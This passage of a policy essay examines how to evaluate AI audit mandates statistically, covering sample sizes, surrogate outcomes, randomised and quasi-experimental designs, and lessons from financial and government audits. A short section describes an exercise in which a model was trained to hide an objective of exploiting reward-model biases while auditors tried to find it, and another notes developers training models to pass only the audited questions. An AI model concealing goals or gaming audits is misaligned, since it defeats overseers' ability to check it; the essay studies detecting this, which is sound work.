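Nobody will run a 25-year study of frontier AI, but a two-year study may well happen. With 12 incidents expected in the comparison group, it would have only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in incidents. If it found no significant effect, a legislator might conclude that audits do not work, but the study would probably produce that result even if audits cut incidents by 30 per cent.

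The formula is optimistic because it assumes that incidents are independent, and AI incidents often share a cause. Between May and August 2026, for example, an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, according to Hoefer. Whether that is one incident or 20 is the sort of question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved. Counting 20 would make the study look larger without adding much information. If incidents always came in batches of five with a common cause, the study would need 150 batches, or 750 incidents, and the 25 years would become 125. Lasting differences between developers make matters worse, since three companies per group are too few for such differences to average out. (The choice of what to randomise affects this too.)

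Incomplete reporting also lengthens the study. If two incidents per developer is the true number and evaluators learn of only 40 per cent of them, the study would take about 62 years instead of 25.

For common harms the outlook is much better. If p₀ is the share of wrong decisions without audits and p₁ the share with them, the number of decisions to check in each group is

7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

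Experts would have to check about 1,350 decisions per group to detect a fall in wrongful denials from 10 to 7 per cent. They would need to check more if errors cluster within organisations, as they will when one faulty program decides thousands of cases. But the work would take only months and a moderate budget. An evaluation of AI audits in hiring or benefits could therefore measure harm directly, while an evaluation of audits of frontier developers probably could not.

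### What it means if no catastrophe has happened

After several years of audits without a catastrophe, supporters may say that audits work and opponents that they were unnecessary. The record supports neither. If each release has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and releases are independent, the chance of none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

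p = 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 audited releases with no catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 30, or 10 per cent per release. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases.

Even that reasoning assumes that every release is equally risky and that any catastrophe would have happened by now. Newer models are more capable, so 30 safe releases of weaker models may be a poor guide to the next. The rule also limits only the estimate of risk, not the effect of audits. If 30 unaudited releases had been equally uneventful, the same upper limit would apply to them, and we could not tell from the comparison whether audits helped.

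### What makes a good surrogate outcome

Doctors learned the danger of surrogates from a heart drug trial. Heart-attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregularities. Around 1990, American researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate, the irregular heartbeats, but killed patients in another way, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

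A surrogate that merely predicts harm is therefore not enough. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition in 1989, under which the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. For AI audits, this would mean that two companies with the same surrogate score have the same expected harm whether or not they have an auditor. In a simple form,

change in harm = b × (change in surrogate) + c,

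where b is the harm that goes with each unit of the surrogate and c is any effect of the audit that bypasses it. Prentice's condition requires c to be zero.

An evaluator might use the number of serious faults left in a model at release as a surrogate for incidents. If each fault causes 0.2 incidents a year and audits reduce the faults from ten to six, the evaluator predicts 0.8 fewer incidents a year. But if preparing for the audit takes engineers away from monitoring and this adds 0.5 incidents, the real fall is only 0.3. The average number of incidents per fault may also change, because a company that wants a good report will start with the faults that are cheapest to fix. If the four it fixes were nearly harmless, the lost monitoring will raise incidents by about 0.5 even though the surrogate improved by 40 per cent.

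Audit scores are an especially weak surrogate, because companies can improve them without changing anything else. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) listed "overfitting to audits" and false confidence among the limits of auditing. A developer that knows which dangerous questions an auditor asks can train its model to refuse those questions and little else. The score also comes from the auditor whose work is being evaluated, so a more lenient auditor would appear to make the company safer.

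The number of faults fixed before release is a closer proxy for harm, since a repair changes the product, but it is hard to interpret. If developer A fixes 12 of 20 serious faults in its model and developer B fixes five of six, A has made more repairs but still releases a model with eight serious faults, compared with one in B's. The number of faults left matters, and an independent team can estimate it by testing the released products of audited and unaudited companies in the same way and weighting each fault by the damage it could do. The team should not tell the auditors what it will test.

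Near misses are the natural substitute for catastrophes, and they are more frequent. If each of three developers had 20 a year, the comparison group would reach 150 in two and a half years instead of 25 years. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for recording AI near misses, and GovAI wants governments to make reporting them compulsory. Voluntary reports would bring back the earlier problem of changing detection. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, cites research on American airlines in which accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. Similarly, if reported AI near misses rose after a well-publicised disaster, the cause might be increased attention more than increased danger.

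Evaluators can test a surrogate where the real harm is common. They could check whether companies with fewer security faults at release later suffer fewer break-ins, and whether the audit schemes that reduce faults the most also reduce break-ins the most. The second check is more important because it shows what happens when somebody deliberately changes the surrogate. Passing both checks would not prove that the same surrogate works for biological weapons, where no such check is possible. For catastrophes, the case for a surrogate will always depend partly on an argument about how the harm would occur.

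### Testing auditors with planted faults

Evaluators can test whether auditors detect faults much more easily than whether audits prevent harm. An evaluator hides known faults in some systems or records, leaves others clean, and asks auditors to examine them all. The evaluator then measures the hit rate, which is the share of planted faults the auditors find, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean ones they flag. Both rates are necessary because an auditor who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

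*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was to exploit known biases in the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. Other teams, which did not know the objective, examined the model's behaviour, inner workings and training data. Several found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

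The result suggests that an auditor's access matters a great deal, though a single team may also have failed because it was less skilled or lucky. An exercise with one faulty model also cannot measure the false-alarm rate. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques more broadly, on models with hidden behaviours. A government would also need to know how well ordinary audit firms use such techniques with the time and access the law gives them.

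Suppose a firm examines 40 systems, half of them with a planted fault. It flags 14 of the 20 faulty ones and four of the 20 clean ones, for a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The meaning of a real report from this firm depends on how common such faults are. If 100 of 1,000 real systems have one, the firm will flag 70 of those and 180 of the 900 clean systems. Only 70 of its 250 warnings, or 28 per cent, will be correct. Of the 750 systems it passes, 30 will be faulty, so a clean report reduces the chance of a fault from 10 to 4 per cent, which is useful but far from a guarantee. The 70 per cent hit rate is also uncertain, because with 20 planted faults its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

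These tests need far fewer cases than a study of incidents. About 36 planted faults for each kind of auditor would be enough, by the formula for wrongful denials, to distinguish experts who find 50 per cent of the faults from novices who find 20 per cent. A regulator could run such a test before a mandate began and repeat it every year as a condition of an auditor's licence.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the worst real faults look like. Some should be in the paperwork, such as a missing safety test or an altered log, because much of an audit is reading documents. Auditors should not know which assignments contain planted faults, or they may work harder on those. At a real developer, a few senior staff would have to know about the faults and remove them afterwards, and the regulator would have to approve the deception in advance.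 Evaluators should also investigate every apparent false alarm, because the auditor may have found a fault that nobody planted.

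## Which randomised designs could test AI assurance?

Randomised trials could show whether audits reduce the harm from AI systems that thousands of organisations use, such as hiring, lending and health software. There are too few frontier developers for a trial that compares them with one another. A government preparing a mandate can use a lottery to decide which companies enter the regime first, which get a deeper audit, who audits them, which are offered a subsidised audit, or which rules the auditors work under. Each lottery measures a different effect, and none measures the whole effect of a mandate without further assumptions.

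### What to randomise

An evaluator has to choose the unit to randomise, which could be a developer, a model release, a deployed system, a customer's site or an auditor.

There are 20 ways to choose which three of six frontier developers to audit, and randomisation makes each equally likely. If audits do nothing, the three developers with the fewest incidents have a 1 in 20 chance of all being in the audited group and the same chance of all being in the other. Even the clearest possible result would therefore have a two-sided p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if audits had no effect) of 10 per cent, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. Counting incidents for longer doesn't help unless the analyst assumes that the developers would have been alike without audits.

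The threshold should arguably be stricter. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. Their guidelines are for trials of how AI tools affect the people who use them, but much of the advice applies equally well to audits. A trial with equal numbers of audited and unaudited developers would need at least six in each group to reach that threshold, even if every audited developer did better than every unaudited one.

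Randomising model releases gives a larger sample than randomising developers, but one company's releases share staff, training data and test procedures. If an audit of the March release leads the company to improve its testing, the June release will be safer too, even if the lottery put it in the comparison group. The trial would then underestimate the effect of audits.

Deployed systems are much better suited to a randomised trial. Suppose 10 per cent of lending systems have an incident each year and audits would halve that rate. By the formula used earlier for wrongful denials, a trial would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), written for British officials who use AI in public services, lists other conditions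 for a feasible trial: a well-defined population, well-defined outcomes and a reasonably stable programme. Trials in hiring and lending can meet these conditions if the government has a list of who uses the software.

However, many of those systems are copies of the same product. If an audit at one employer finds a fault in the software and the vendor repairs it for every customer, employers in the comparison group benefit too. In that case, the lottery should assign whole products, each with all its customers. If the faults lie in how each customer sets up the software, the lottery can assign individual sites instead.

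Assigning products costs statistical power, because customers of the same product tend to have similar results. With m customers per product, the trial needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many customers as it would if they were independent, where ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between products. With 1,000 employers, 20 to a product, and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 1,000 employers provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

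Testing a rule aimed at auditors, such as a bonus for accuracy, usually requires randomising by auditor rather than by client. An auditor who expects a backcheck at one client may become more careful at all of them, unless auditors know which clients the backchecks cover, as they did in Gujarat.

### Choosing who goes first, and who gets a deeper audit

If a government has already decided on a mandate, it can draw lots for the order in which companies enter it. Suppose a law will cover 3,000 lending systems, but auditors can take on only 1,000 new ones a year. In the first year, the evaluator compares 1,000 audited systems with 2,000 that are waiting. In the second year, the evaluator compares 2,000 with 1,000. By the third year every system is audited, so there is no comparison group. This design includes companies that would never have volunteered for a trial. The lottery is also easy to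 defend, because the shortage of auditors means some companies have to wait.

This design estimates the effect of having audits now instead of later. The estimate will be biased if companies waiting for an audit react to their assigned date. Suppose there would be ten incidents per 100 systems without the law and seven with audits, a true reduction of three. If the waiting companies prepare early and have nine incidents, the estimated reduction is only two. If they put off repairs until their audit is due and have 11, the estimate is four. Measurements taken before the government announced the law would help to reveal either reaction.

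Analysts can also introduce error by comparing newly audited companies with those that already have audits. If incidents fall from ten to seven in the new group while still falling from seven to five in the first group, subtracting one change from the other gives a reduction of only one. Each new group should be compared only with companies still waiting for audits.

When a law already requires a basic audit of every company, the regulator can select some companies at random for a deeper one. America's lottery for workplace inspections worked in much the same way. Comparing the selected companies with the rest measures the effect of the extra depth, but not the value of the basic audit. It also misses deterrence, because companies that know they might be selected may all fix their worst faults in advance, and those selected will then look little better than the rest.

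To measure deterrence, the regulator can randomise the chance of selection and tell companies what it is. The economist Benjamin Olken did this with village road projects in Indonesia in the 2000s. When villages were told that their chance of a government audit had risen from the usual 4 per cent to 100 per cent, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points.

Random selection could be useful even within frontier developers. If each of six companies has made 60 specific safety commitments, an auditor could pick half of the 360 at random for a thorough check, and another team could test all 360 without warning six months later. Comparing the two halves would show whether thorough checks improve compliance with the commitments they cover, but not whether compliance reduces harm. It would also underestimate the benefit if checking one commitment made a company more careful about the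 others.

### Offering audits at random

A government that cannot compel companies to have their systems audited can use an encouragement design, in which it offers a subsidised audit to a random group of companies and leaves the others to decide for themselves whether to get one. Suppose 60 per cent of the systems in the offered group are audited, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. Suppose also that, over the following year, the offered group has eight incidents per 100 systems and the other group has ten.

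The offer therefore prevented two incidents per 100 systems. This is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they were audited. A government considering subsidising audits needs to know this effect.

Finding the effect of the audit itself takes another step. If the offer never puts anyone off, there are three kinds of company. Those responsible for 20 per cent of systems would get an audit anyway, those responsible for 40 per cent refuse even with the subsidy, and the remaining 40 per cent get one only because of the offer. The lottery spreads all three evenly between the groups. The eager companies have audits in both groups and the refusers have them in neither, so neither can explain the difference in incidents. All of it comes from the persuaded companies, for which the audit prevented

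(10 − 8) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = 5 incidents per 100 systems.

Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It depends on four assumptions:

- The lottery was fair.
- The offer affected incidents only by leading to audits.
- No company refused an audit because of the offer.
- Audits at one company did not change incidents at another.

The assumption that the offer works only through audits can easily fail. If the letter containing the offer also lists common faults, some companies may fix them without an audit. If the letter alone prevents 0.5 incidents per 100 systems, the audits account for only 1.5 of the two incidents prevented, and their effect on the persuaded group is 1.5 ÷ 0.4 = 3.75. The error is much larger when the offer persuades few companies. If it had raised the share with audits only from 20 to 25 per cent, the same letter would have added 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10 incidents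 to the estimate.

Even a correct figure of five applies only to the persuaded companies. A mandate would also bring in the refusers, while the eager companies would have had audits without it. If q is the number of incidents that audits would prevent per 100 of the refusers' systems, the mandate prevents

0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × q = 2 + 0.4q

per 100 systems overall. That is two if audits achieve nothing at the refusers and four if they work as well there as at the persuaded companies.

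The government can learn something about the refusers by also randomising the size of the subsidy. If offering free audits raises the share of systems audited from 60 to 80 per cent and incidents fall from 8 to 7.6 per 100 systems, audits prevented 2 incidents per 100 systems (0.4 ÷ 0.2) among those audited only because of the larger offer. That would suggest audits achieve less at more reluctant companies.

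The main drawback is the number of systems needed. Detecting a fall from ten incidents per 100 systems to eight takes about 3,200 systems in each group. If everyone offered an audit had one and nobody else did, the difference between the groups would be larger, and 430 in each would be enough. Kelly and colleagues recommend using the intention-to-treat comparison as the main analysis and the complier effect as a check. That is sensible here too, since the intention-to-treat comparison needs fewer assumptions.

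### Assigning auditors and separating the parts of an audit

When companies choose their own auditors, an auditor that fails few systems may just have safer clients. Random assignment removes that explanation. If auditor X fails 30 per cent of its randomly assigned systems and auditor Y fails 10 per cent, and the gap is larger than chance would produce, then X is stricter. The regulator still needs backchecks or planted faults to find out which auditor is right.

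The same lottery can help to estimate the effect of failing an audit. Suppose that X's systems later have eight incidents per 100 and Y's have nine. X failed an extra 20 per cent of systems, so failing them seems to have prevented 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 incidents per 100 of those systems. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for offers, because strict auditors may also give better advice to the companies they pass, which would explain part of the reduction. The design also does not show what would happen without audits.

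Random assignment may also send auditors to systems they do not understand. The regulator can reduce this risk by drawing lots only among auditors qualified for that type of system.

A factorial trial can show which features of an audit regime matter by testing several at once, in every combination. It could test three features from the reforms in Gujarat and Illinois: payment from a central pool instead of by the client, backchecks, and publication of the report. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. With 1,600 audits there are 200 for each combination, but the estimate for backchecks compares all 800 audits that have them with all 800 that do not. The estimates for payment and publication use the same 1,600 audits, so the trial can estimate all three effects with roughly as many audits as it would need for one.

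The averages can mislead if the features work only together. The following invented figures show the share of planted faults that auditors report.

| | No backchecks | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 40% | 45% |
| Central pool pays | 45% | 75% |

Central payment adds five percentage points without backchecks and 30 with them. The average, 17.5 points, is wrong for any regime a government might adopt. The difference between the two effects, called an interaction, is harder to measure than an average because it compares four small groups instead of two large ones. Kelly and colleagues note that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to detect a main effect of the same size. An evaluator who suspects that the effects of backchecks and central payment depend on each other might therefore drop publication from the trial and assign more audits to the remaining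 combinations.

Regulators sometimes add features one at a time instead. The SEC, for example, tested new trading rules on the shares of about 1,200 small companies, split into three groups, with another 1,400 for comparison. The first group had wider steps between quoted prices, the second also had limits on trading prices, and the third had both plus a rule on trading away from exchanges. This design shows what each rule adds to those before it, but not what the later rules would do alone.

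### How spillovers distorted a pilot of short selling

All these designs can fail if the regime changes what happens in the comparison group. The SEC's Regulation SHO pilot offers a rare chance to see how much this matters, because the regulator later extended the change to everyone.

In May 2005 the SEC suspended the "uptick rule" on short sales for 1,000 companies' shares. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The rule required short sales on the New York Stock Exchange to be at a higher price than the last sale, or at the same price if the most recent price change had been upwards. To choose the companies, the SEC ranked the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American companies, by trading volume and took every third one, which is nearly as good as choosing at random. It abolished the rule for all shares in July 2007.

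Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019), in *Potential pilot problems*, examined how aggressively short sellers traded in the 20 trading days before and after each change. Aggressive sellers accept a worse price to sell at once instead of waiting for a better one. The table shows the change in this price concession, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

| | Pilot begins, 2005 | Rule ends for all, 2007 |
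|---|---|---|
| Shares newly freed from the rule | +1.94 | +3.82 |
| Comparison shares | −1.58 | +1.11 |
| Difference between the two | 3.52 | 2.71 |

A standard analysis reports only the difference, assuming that the rule change did not affect the comparison shares. In 2005 that difference was 3.52, 81 per cent more than the actual change in the freed shares. In 2007 it was 2.71, 29 per cent less than the actual change.

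Boehmer and colleagues suggest different causes for the two errors. In 2005 short sellers probably moved from shares that still had the rule to those that did not. In 2007 they became able to sell a long list of shares at once, for example to bet against a whole index, so they became more aggressive even in shares that had been free of the rule for two years. The proportion of short-sale orders priced for immediate sale also rose in 2007, by about four percentage points in both groups, so the standard comparison showed no significant effect on that measure.

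The spillover estimates are less secure than the differences because they compare the same shares before and after, so anything else that changed in the market during those weeks would affect them. Adjusting for market conditions changed the 2007 spillover from 1.11 to 0.81 and the 2005 spillover from −1.58 to −1.83, but neither disappeared. The researchers still favour randomised pilots, as long as the designers consider in advance how the comparison group might react.

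Audits could cause errors in either direction, since attackers may move to unaudited companies and those companies may copy their competitors' repairs.

### Varying the share of companies with audits

An evaluator can measure spillovers with a saturation design, which randomly sets the share s of companies to audit in each group, such as a region, and then randomly chooses which companies in the group to audit. Let Y(1, s) be the average harm at an audited company when a share s of its group is audited, and Y(0, s) the average harm at an unaudited one. An ordinary pilot estimates Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), but a mandate's effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

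Suppose criminals use banks' AI systems to commit fraud, and look for a weaker bank nearby when one improves its defences. A trial might produce these numbers of incidents per 100 systems.

| Share of the region's banks with audits | Audited banks | Unaudited banks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 12 |
| All | 9 | – |

A pilot that audited half the banks would find six fewer incidents at the audited banks than at the others. Mandating audits at every bank would prevent only one incident, because criminals would no longer have easier targets and would try harder at audited banks. Detecting this difference requires comparing regions where no banks are audited with regions where all of them are.

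Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly set the share of eligible people offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Eight months later, stable jobs were significantly more common among the people assigned to the programme than among the others. But Crépon and colleagues concluded that the gains did not last and had come partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. The programme seemed to have very little net benefit, although a simple comparison of the two groups would have made it look successful.

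*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows that the more a design varies the share treated in order to reveal spillovers, the less power it has to detect the average difference between treated people and untreated groups. The method also requires many groups that do not affect one another. In *Potential Pilot Problems*, a set of slides on the short-selling pilot, Jones (2014) wrote that "most regulatory pilots are one village". The same is true of frontier AI, because the same few companies sell to the whole world and an attacker anywhere can switch between them. Hospitals, local lenders and employers are easier to divide into regions. Requiring audits of every company in a region would also give some idea of what happens when all companies need an auditor at once, provided that auditors cannot travel in from elsewhere.

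### An illustrative trial of AI hiring tools

The following protocol is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are invented.

A hypothetical country is about to require audits of hiring software. It first makes vendors register every product that scores or rejects job applicants, along with the employers that use it. This gives evaluators a list of products and their users, which New York lacks. All 480 registered products enter the trial. Evaluators randomly assign products rather than employers, so that a vendor's repairs to an audited product do not reach the comparison group. They randomise separately among products with many customers and products with few, so that the largest do not all end up in the same group.

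The trial has three groups of 160 products. Products in the waiting group need no audit for two years. Those in the ordinary group need one at once, from an auditor that the vendor chooses and pays. Those in the strict group also need one at once, but the regulator assigns the auditor at random and pays from a central pool, and a second team repeats part of the work. The main comparison is between the ordinary and waiting groups, because ordinary audits are what the law would require. Comparing the strict and ordinary groups shows whether the stricter rules are worth their cost.

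The trial measures discrimination against women. During the second year, testers send employers pairs of invented applications for advertised jobs, without warning them. The two applicants are equally qualified, but one has a man's name and the other a woman's. The wording differs slightly so that the software does not reject one as a duplicate, and a lottery decides which version has which name. For each pair, the testers record who reaches the next stage. The primary outcome is the gap between the men's and women's success rates, in percentage points.

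Testers do not know which group a product is in, and vendors, employers and auditors do not know when the tests will happen. The tests measure the employer's decision, not the software's score, so they would detect the harm if an employer replaced its software with more biased recruiters. For the same reason, each employer stays in the group of the product it used at the start, even if it drops that product.

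Suppose that without audits only the man succeeds in 12 per cent of pairs and only the woman in 6 per cent, a gap of six points, and that the trial should be able to detect a fall to three. The result for a pair is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of about 0.18. At the stricter threshold of p < 0.005 and with 80 per cent power, the multiplier of 7.85 in the earlier formulas becomes 13.3, so each group needs

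13.3 × (0.18 + 0.18) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 5,300 pairs.

Pairs sent to users of the same product are not independent, so the trial needs more of them. With 100 pairs per product and an intracluster correlation of ρ = 0.02, the number needed per group rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three, to nearly 16,000 pairs. That requires 160 products per group and 96,000 applications in all.

A project of this size is possible. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American employers. They found that Black-sounding names reduced the chance of a reply by only about two percentage points. If the gap between men and women were that small, detecting a halving of it would take nine times as many pairs, before allowing for similarity within products. The evaluators should therefore measure the gap in a small pilot before choosing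 the sample size.

Before the lottery, they should also pre-register the trial by publishing the primary outcome, the sample and the planned analysis in a dated entry on a public registry. The Regulation SHO pilot shows the risk of choosing outcomes afterwards, since more than 80 papers reused its data to look for effects on everything from corporate investment to workplace safety. *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) counted 434 outcomes, of which the original papers had reported 219 as statistically significant. Only about 10 per cent survived a correction for the number of tests. If the pilot had affected none of the 434, about 22 would still have been significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

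Analysts' choices of sample and method can also produce false results. *The Road to False Positives* (2024) re-examined the main findings of ten of these studies with one simple method, and none held up. The SEC had assigned the shares almost at random, but researchers could still choose how to analyse the data. A registered plan makes such choices visible. It should name one primary outcome and label everything else as secondary or exploratory.

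The plan also needs a stopping rule. An analyst who checks the data five times at the 5 per cent level, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 per cent chance of a false positive. In this trial, an independent committee would check the results once, halfway through the tests. It would stop the trial early for success only if p were below 0.0001, which hardly changes the overall risk of a false positive. It would stop audits in a group if they appeared to widen the gap and p were below 0.01, because evidence of harm should not have to meet as high a standard. It would not stop the trial just because audits seemed useless, since a precise finding of little effect would be valuable to a legislature.

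The committee also needs a rule for individual products. If the tests found a gap of more than 20 points for a product in the waiting group, it would be hard to justify saying nothing for another year. The committee would tell the regulator, and the product would stay in its original group for the analysis. This would make audits look slightly less effective than they are.

Reporting of AI trials could be better. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 medical trials, which had a median of only 100 participants. Only 23 per cent of the reports gave full details of the AI version used, and 36.5 per cent fully covered the AI's errors. The marking was strict, because a report had to answer every question on an item to pass. Still, a reader who does not know the version cannot tell which product the result applies to.

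Version changes during a trial are a common difficulty. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners to examine trials of how AI affects people's performance. The solutions it describes include test systems that keep track of versions. Holding the model version fixed during a study, as Kelly and colleagues advise, would be a mistake in a trial of audits, because audits work by getting vendors to change their products. The evaluators should instead record the version at every test, so they can tell whether a gap narrowed after a repair an auditor requested or after a routine update that reached all three groups.

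The final report should also give men's and women's success rates separately in each group, along with the number of employers that stopped using the software. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting harms for every group, whether or not they are statistically significant. In hiring, a vendor can close the gap between the two rates by rejecting more men, which would count as a success on the primary outcome without helping any women.

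## What can be learned without randomising?

Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of an audit rule without a lottery if the rule reaches some organisations earlier than others, or exempts some that are similar to those it covers. They have studied the start of American inspections of audit firms this way, as well as a reform that freed small recipients of federal money from audits. The Illinois law will be much harder to study because it covers few developers, starts on the same day for nearly all of them, and applies to companies that sell the same models in every state. Evaluators there will need data from before the audits begin in 2028, and will have to rely partly on weaker evidence.

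### Comparing changes over time

The difference-in-differences method compares the change in a place with a rule to the change over the same period in a place without one. If Y is average harm, the estimate is

(Y after − Y before, with the rule) − (Y after − Y before, without the rule).

Suppose state A starts requiring audits of hospitals' AI software and state B does not. Incidents per 100 hospitals rise from 20 to 24 in A and from 10 to 15 in B. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 4 − 5 = −1, so the audits seem to have prevented one incident per 100 hospitals. The two states can start at different levels, and anything that raises both rates by the same amount, such as wider use of the software, cancels out.

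The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the average gap between the two groups would have stayed constant without the rule (*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, 2026). Under that assumption, A would have had 25 incidents without audits, so the audits prevented one. But an analyst could just as reasonably assume that incidents would have grown by the same percentage in both states. They grew by half in B, so A would have had 30 without audits, and the audits prevented six. The later data cannot show which assumption is right, because nobody can observe A without audits.

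Data from earlier years can help. If the gap between the states was ten incidents in each of the previous five years, it would plausibly have stayed at ten. If it had been widening by one a year, the analyst could project that trend forward. A would then have had 26 incidents without audits, making the effect −2. Projections can fail too, especially when a temporary shock, such as the salmonella outbreak in Southern California, has changed the trend in one place.

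### The staggered start of audit-firm inspections

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another. The PCAOB made limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003. In 2004 it began full annual inspections of every firm with more than 100 public clients, and started inspecting smaller American firms once every three years.

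Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these dates to test whether inspections made company accounts more credible. They measured how far a company's share price moved in the three days around its profit announcement, relative to how surprising the profit was. Investors who trust the accounts should react more strongly to the same surprise.

Before the inspections, a 1 per cent earnings surprise moved the share price by 3.7 per cent. Afterwards it moved the price by about 4.4 per cent, allowing for changes at US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. The estimated increase was small and uncertain after the limited inspections and larger after the full ones.

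Foreign companies might have been on a different trend, so the researchers also looked only at clients of small American audit firms. The first inspections of these firms were spread over three years, so clients of firms not yet inspected could serve as the comparison group. The estimated price response was larger in this comparison, at about 4.7 per cent. This estimate is less secure, because it comes from only 1,338 annual observations and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies.

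The staggered dates were more useful because the outcome was investors' reaction to profit announcements. A company's share price may rise as soon as investors expect better audits, which would blur the difference between early and late inspections. Their reaction to a particular profit announcement should change only once they believe the accounts behind it are more reliable. An evaluator of AI audits should likewise look for outcomes that cannot improve before the audits do.

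### Why credibility is not accuracy

Gipper and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what investors believed. Investors might trust accounts more because they have read about tough new inspections, even if the accounts contain as many errors as before. Errors might also become rarer without investors noticing. Similarly, customers might buy more from an AI developer with a clean audit report, but their confidence would not show that its models were safer.

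Corrections to published accounts are a more direct measure of accounting errors, but they miss errors that nobody has found. The PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) put serious corrections at about 3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2024. Ho (2024), in *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*, reported that the regulator's chair, Erica Williams, thought it too simplistic to treat a low number of corrections as proof of good audits. Inspectors had been finding serious faults in many audits at the time.

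Inspection results are hard to interpret too. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the inspected audits by the four largest firms in its 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Better audits could explain the fall, but so could more lenient inspectors or a selection of easier audits to inspect.

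### Rules that apply above a certain size

Many audit rules exempt small organisations. A regression discontinuity design compares organisations just above the size threshold with those just below it, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. The study of workplaces near the cutoff for OSHA's priority list used this method.

Cuneo, Leder-Luis and Vannutelli (2023), in *Government Audits*, applied it to American cities, which must have an audit if the federal money they receive exceeds a threshold. Crossing the threshold raised the likelihood of an audit by 20 per cent but had no detectable effect on the cities' revenues, taxes or administrative spending. They found no sign that cities manipulated their figures to stay below the threshold. They argue that audits achieve most where there is enough abuse to find and the government is strong enough to punish it, and that American cities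 have too little abuse. However, city budgets might not reveal a small misuse of federal money. The study also measured the effect of a few extra audits, and does not show what would happen if cities no longer expected any.

A change in the same federal rule unexpectedly affected audits of larger organisations. For fiscal years starting after 26 December 2014, the government raised the threshold from $500,000 to $750,000, which exempted about 10 per cent of the nonprofit organisations the rule had covered. The organisations choose and pay their own auditors. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Hajda, Kalmenovitz and Xu (2024) compared two groups of auditors from 2013 to 2018. Auditors in the first group had at least one client below $750,000 in 2015, so they stood to lose business. Those in the second had no client that small, but at least one between $1 million and $1.5 million.

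After the reform, the first group became 3.0 percentage points less likely than the second to give their remaining clients a negative opinion. The rate before the reform was 7.2 per cent. Adverse opinions, which report the most serious problems, fell by 84 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which supports the parallel-trends assumption.

The most likely explanation is that auditors who had lost clients feared losing more. They had 1.6 to 1.9 fewer clients on average after the reform. In the full data, clients that received a negative opinion were also more likely to change auditors or drop out of the audited group.

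A change in the mix of clients is unlikely to explain the fall, because Hajda and colleagues report in slides on the study a similar fall of 2.6 points among clients that were above $750,000 both before and after the reform. The remaining clients might instead have become more careful with their grants. The researchers cannot completely distinguish this from auditor leniency, because they see only the auditor's opinion. Someone would have had to re-examine the same grants to find out which opinions were right.

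AI auditors could come under the same pressure if lawmakers first required audits of many developers and later exempted the smaller ones. The current shortage of qualified auditors gives them some protection, because an auditor who loses one client can probably find another.

### The $500 million threshold in Illinois

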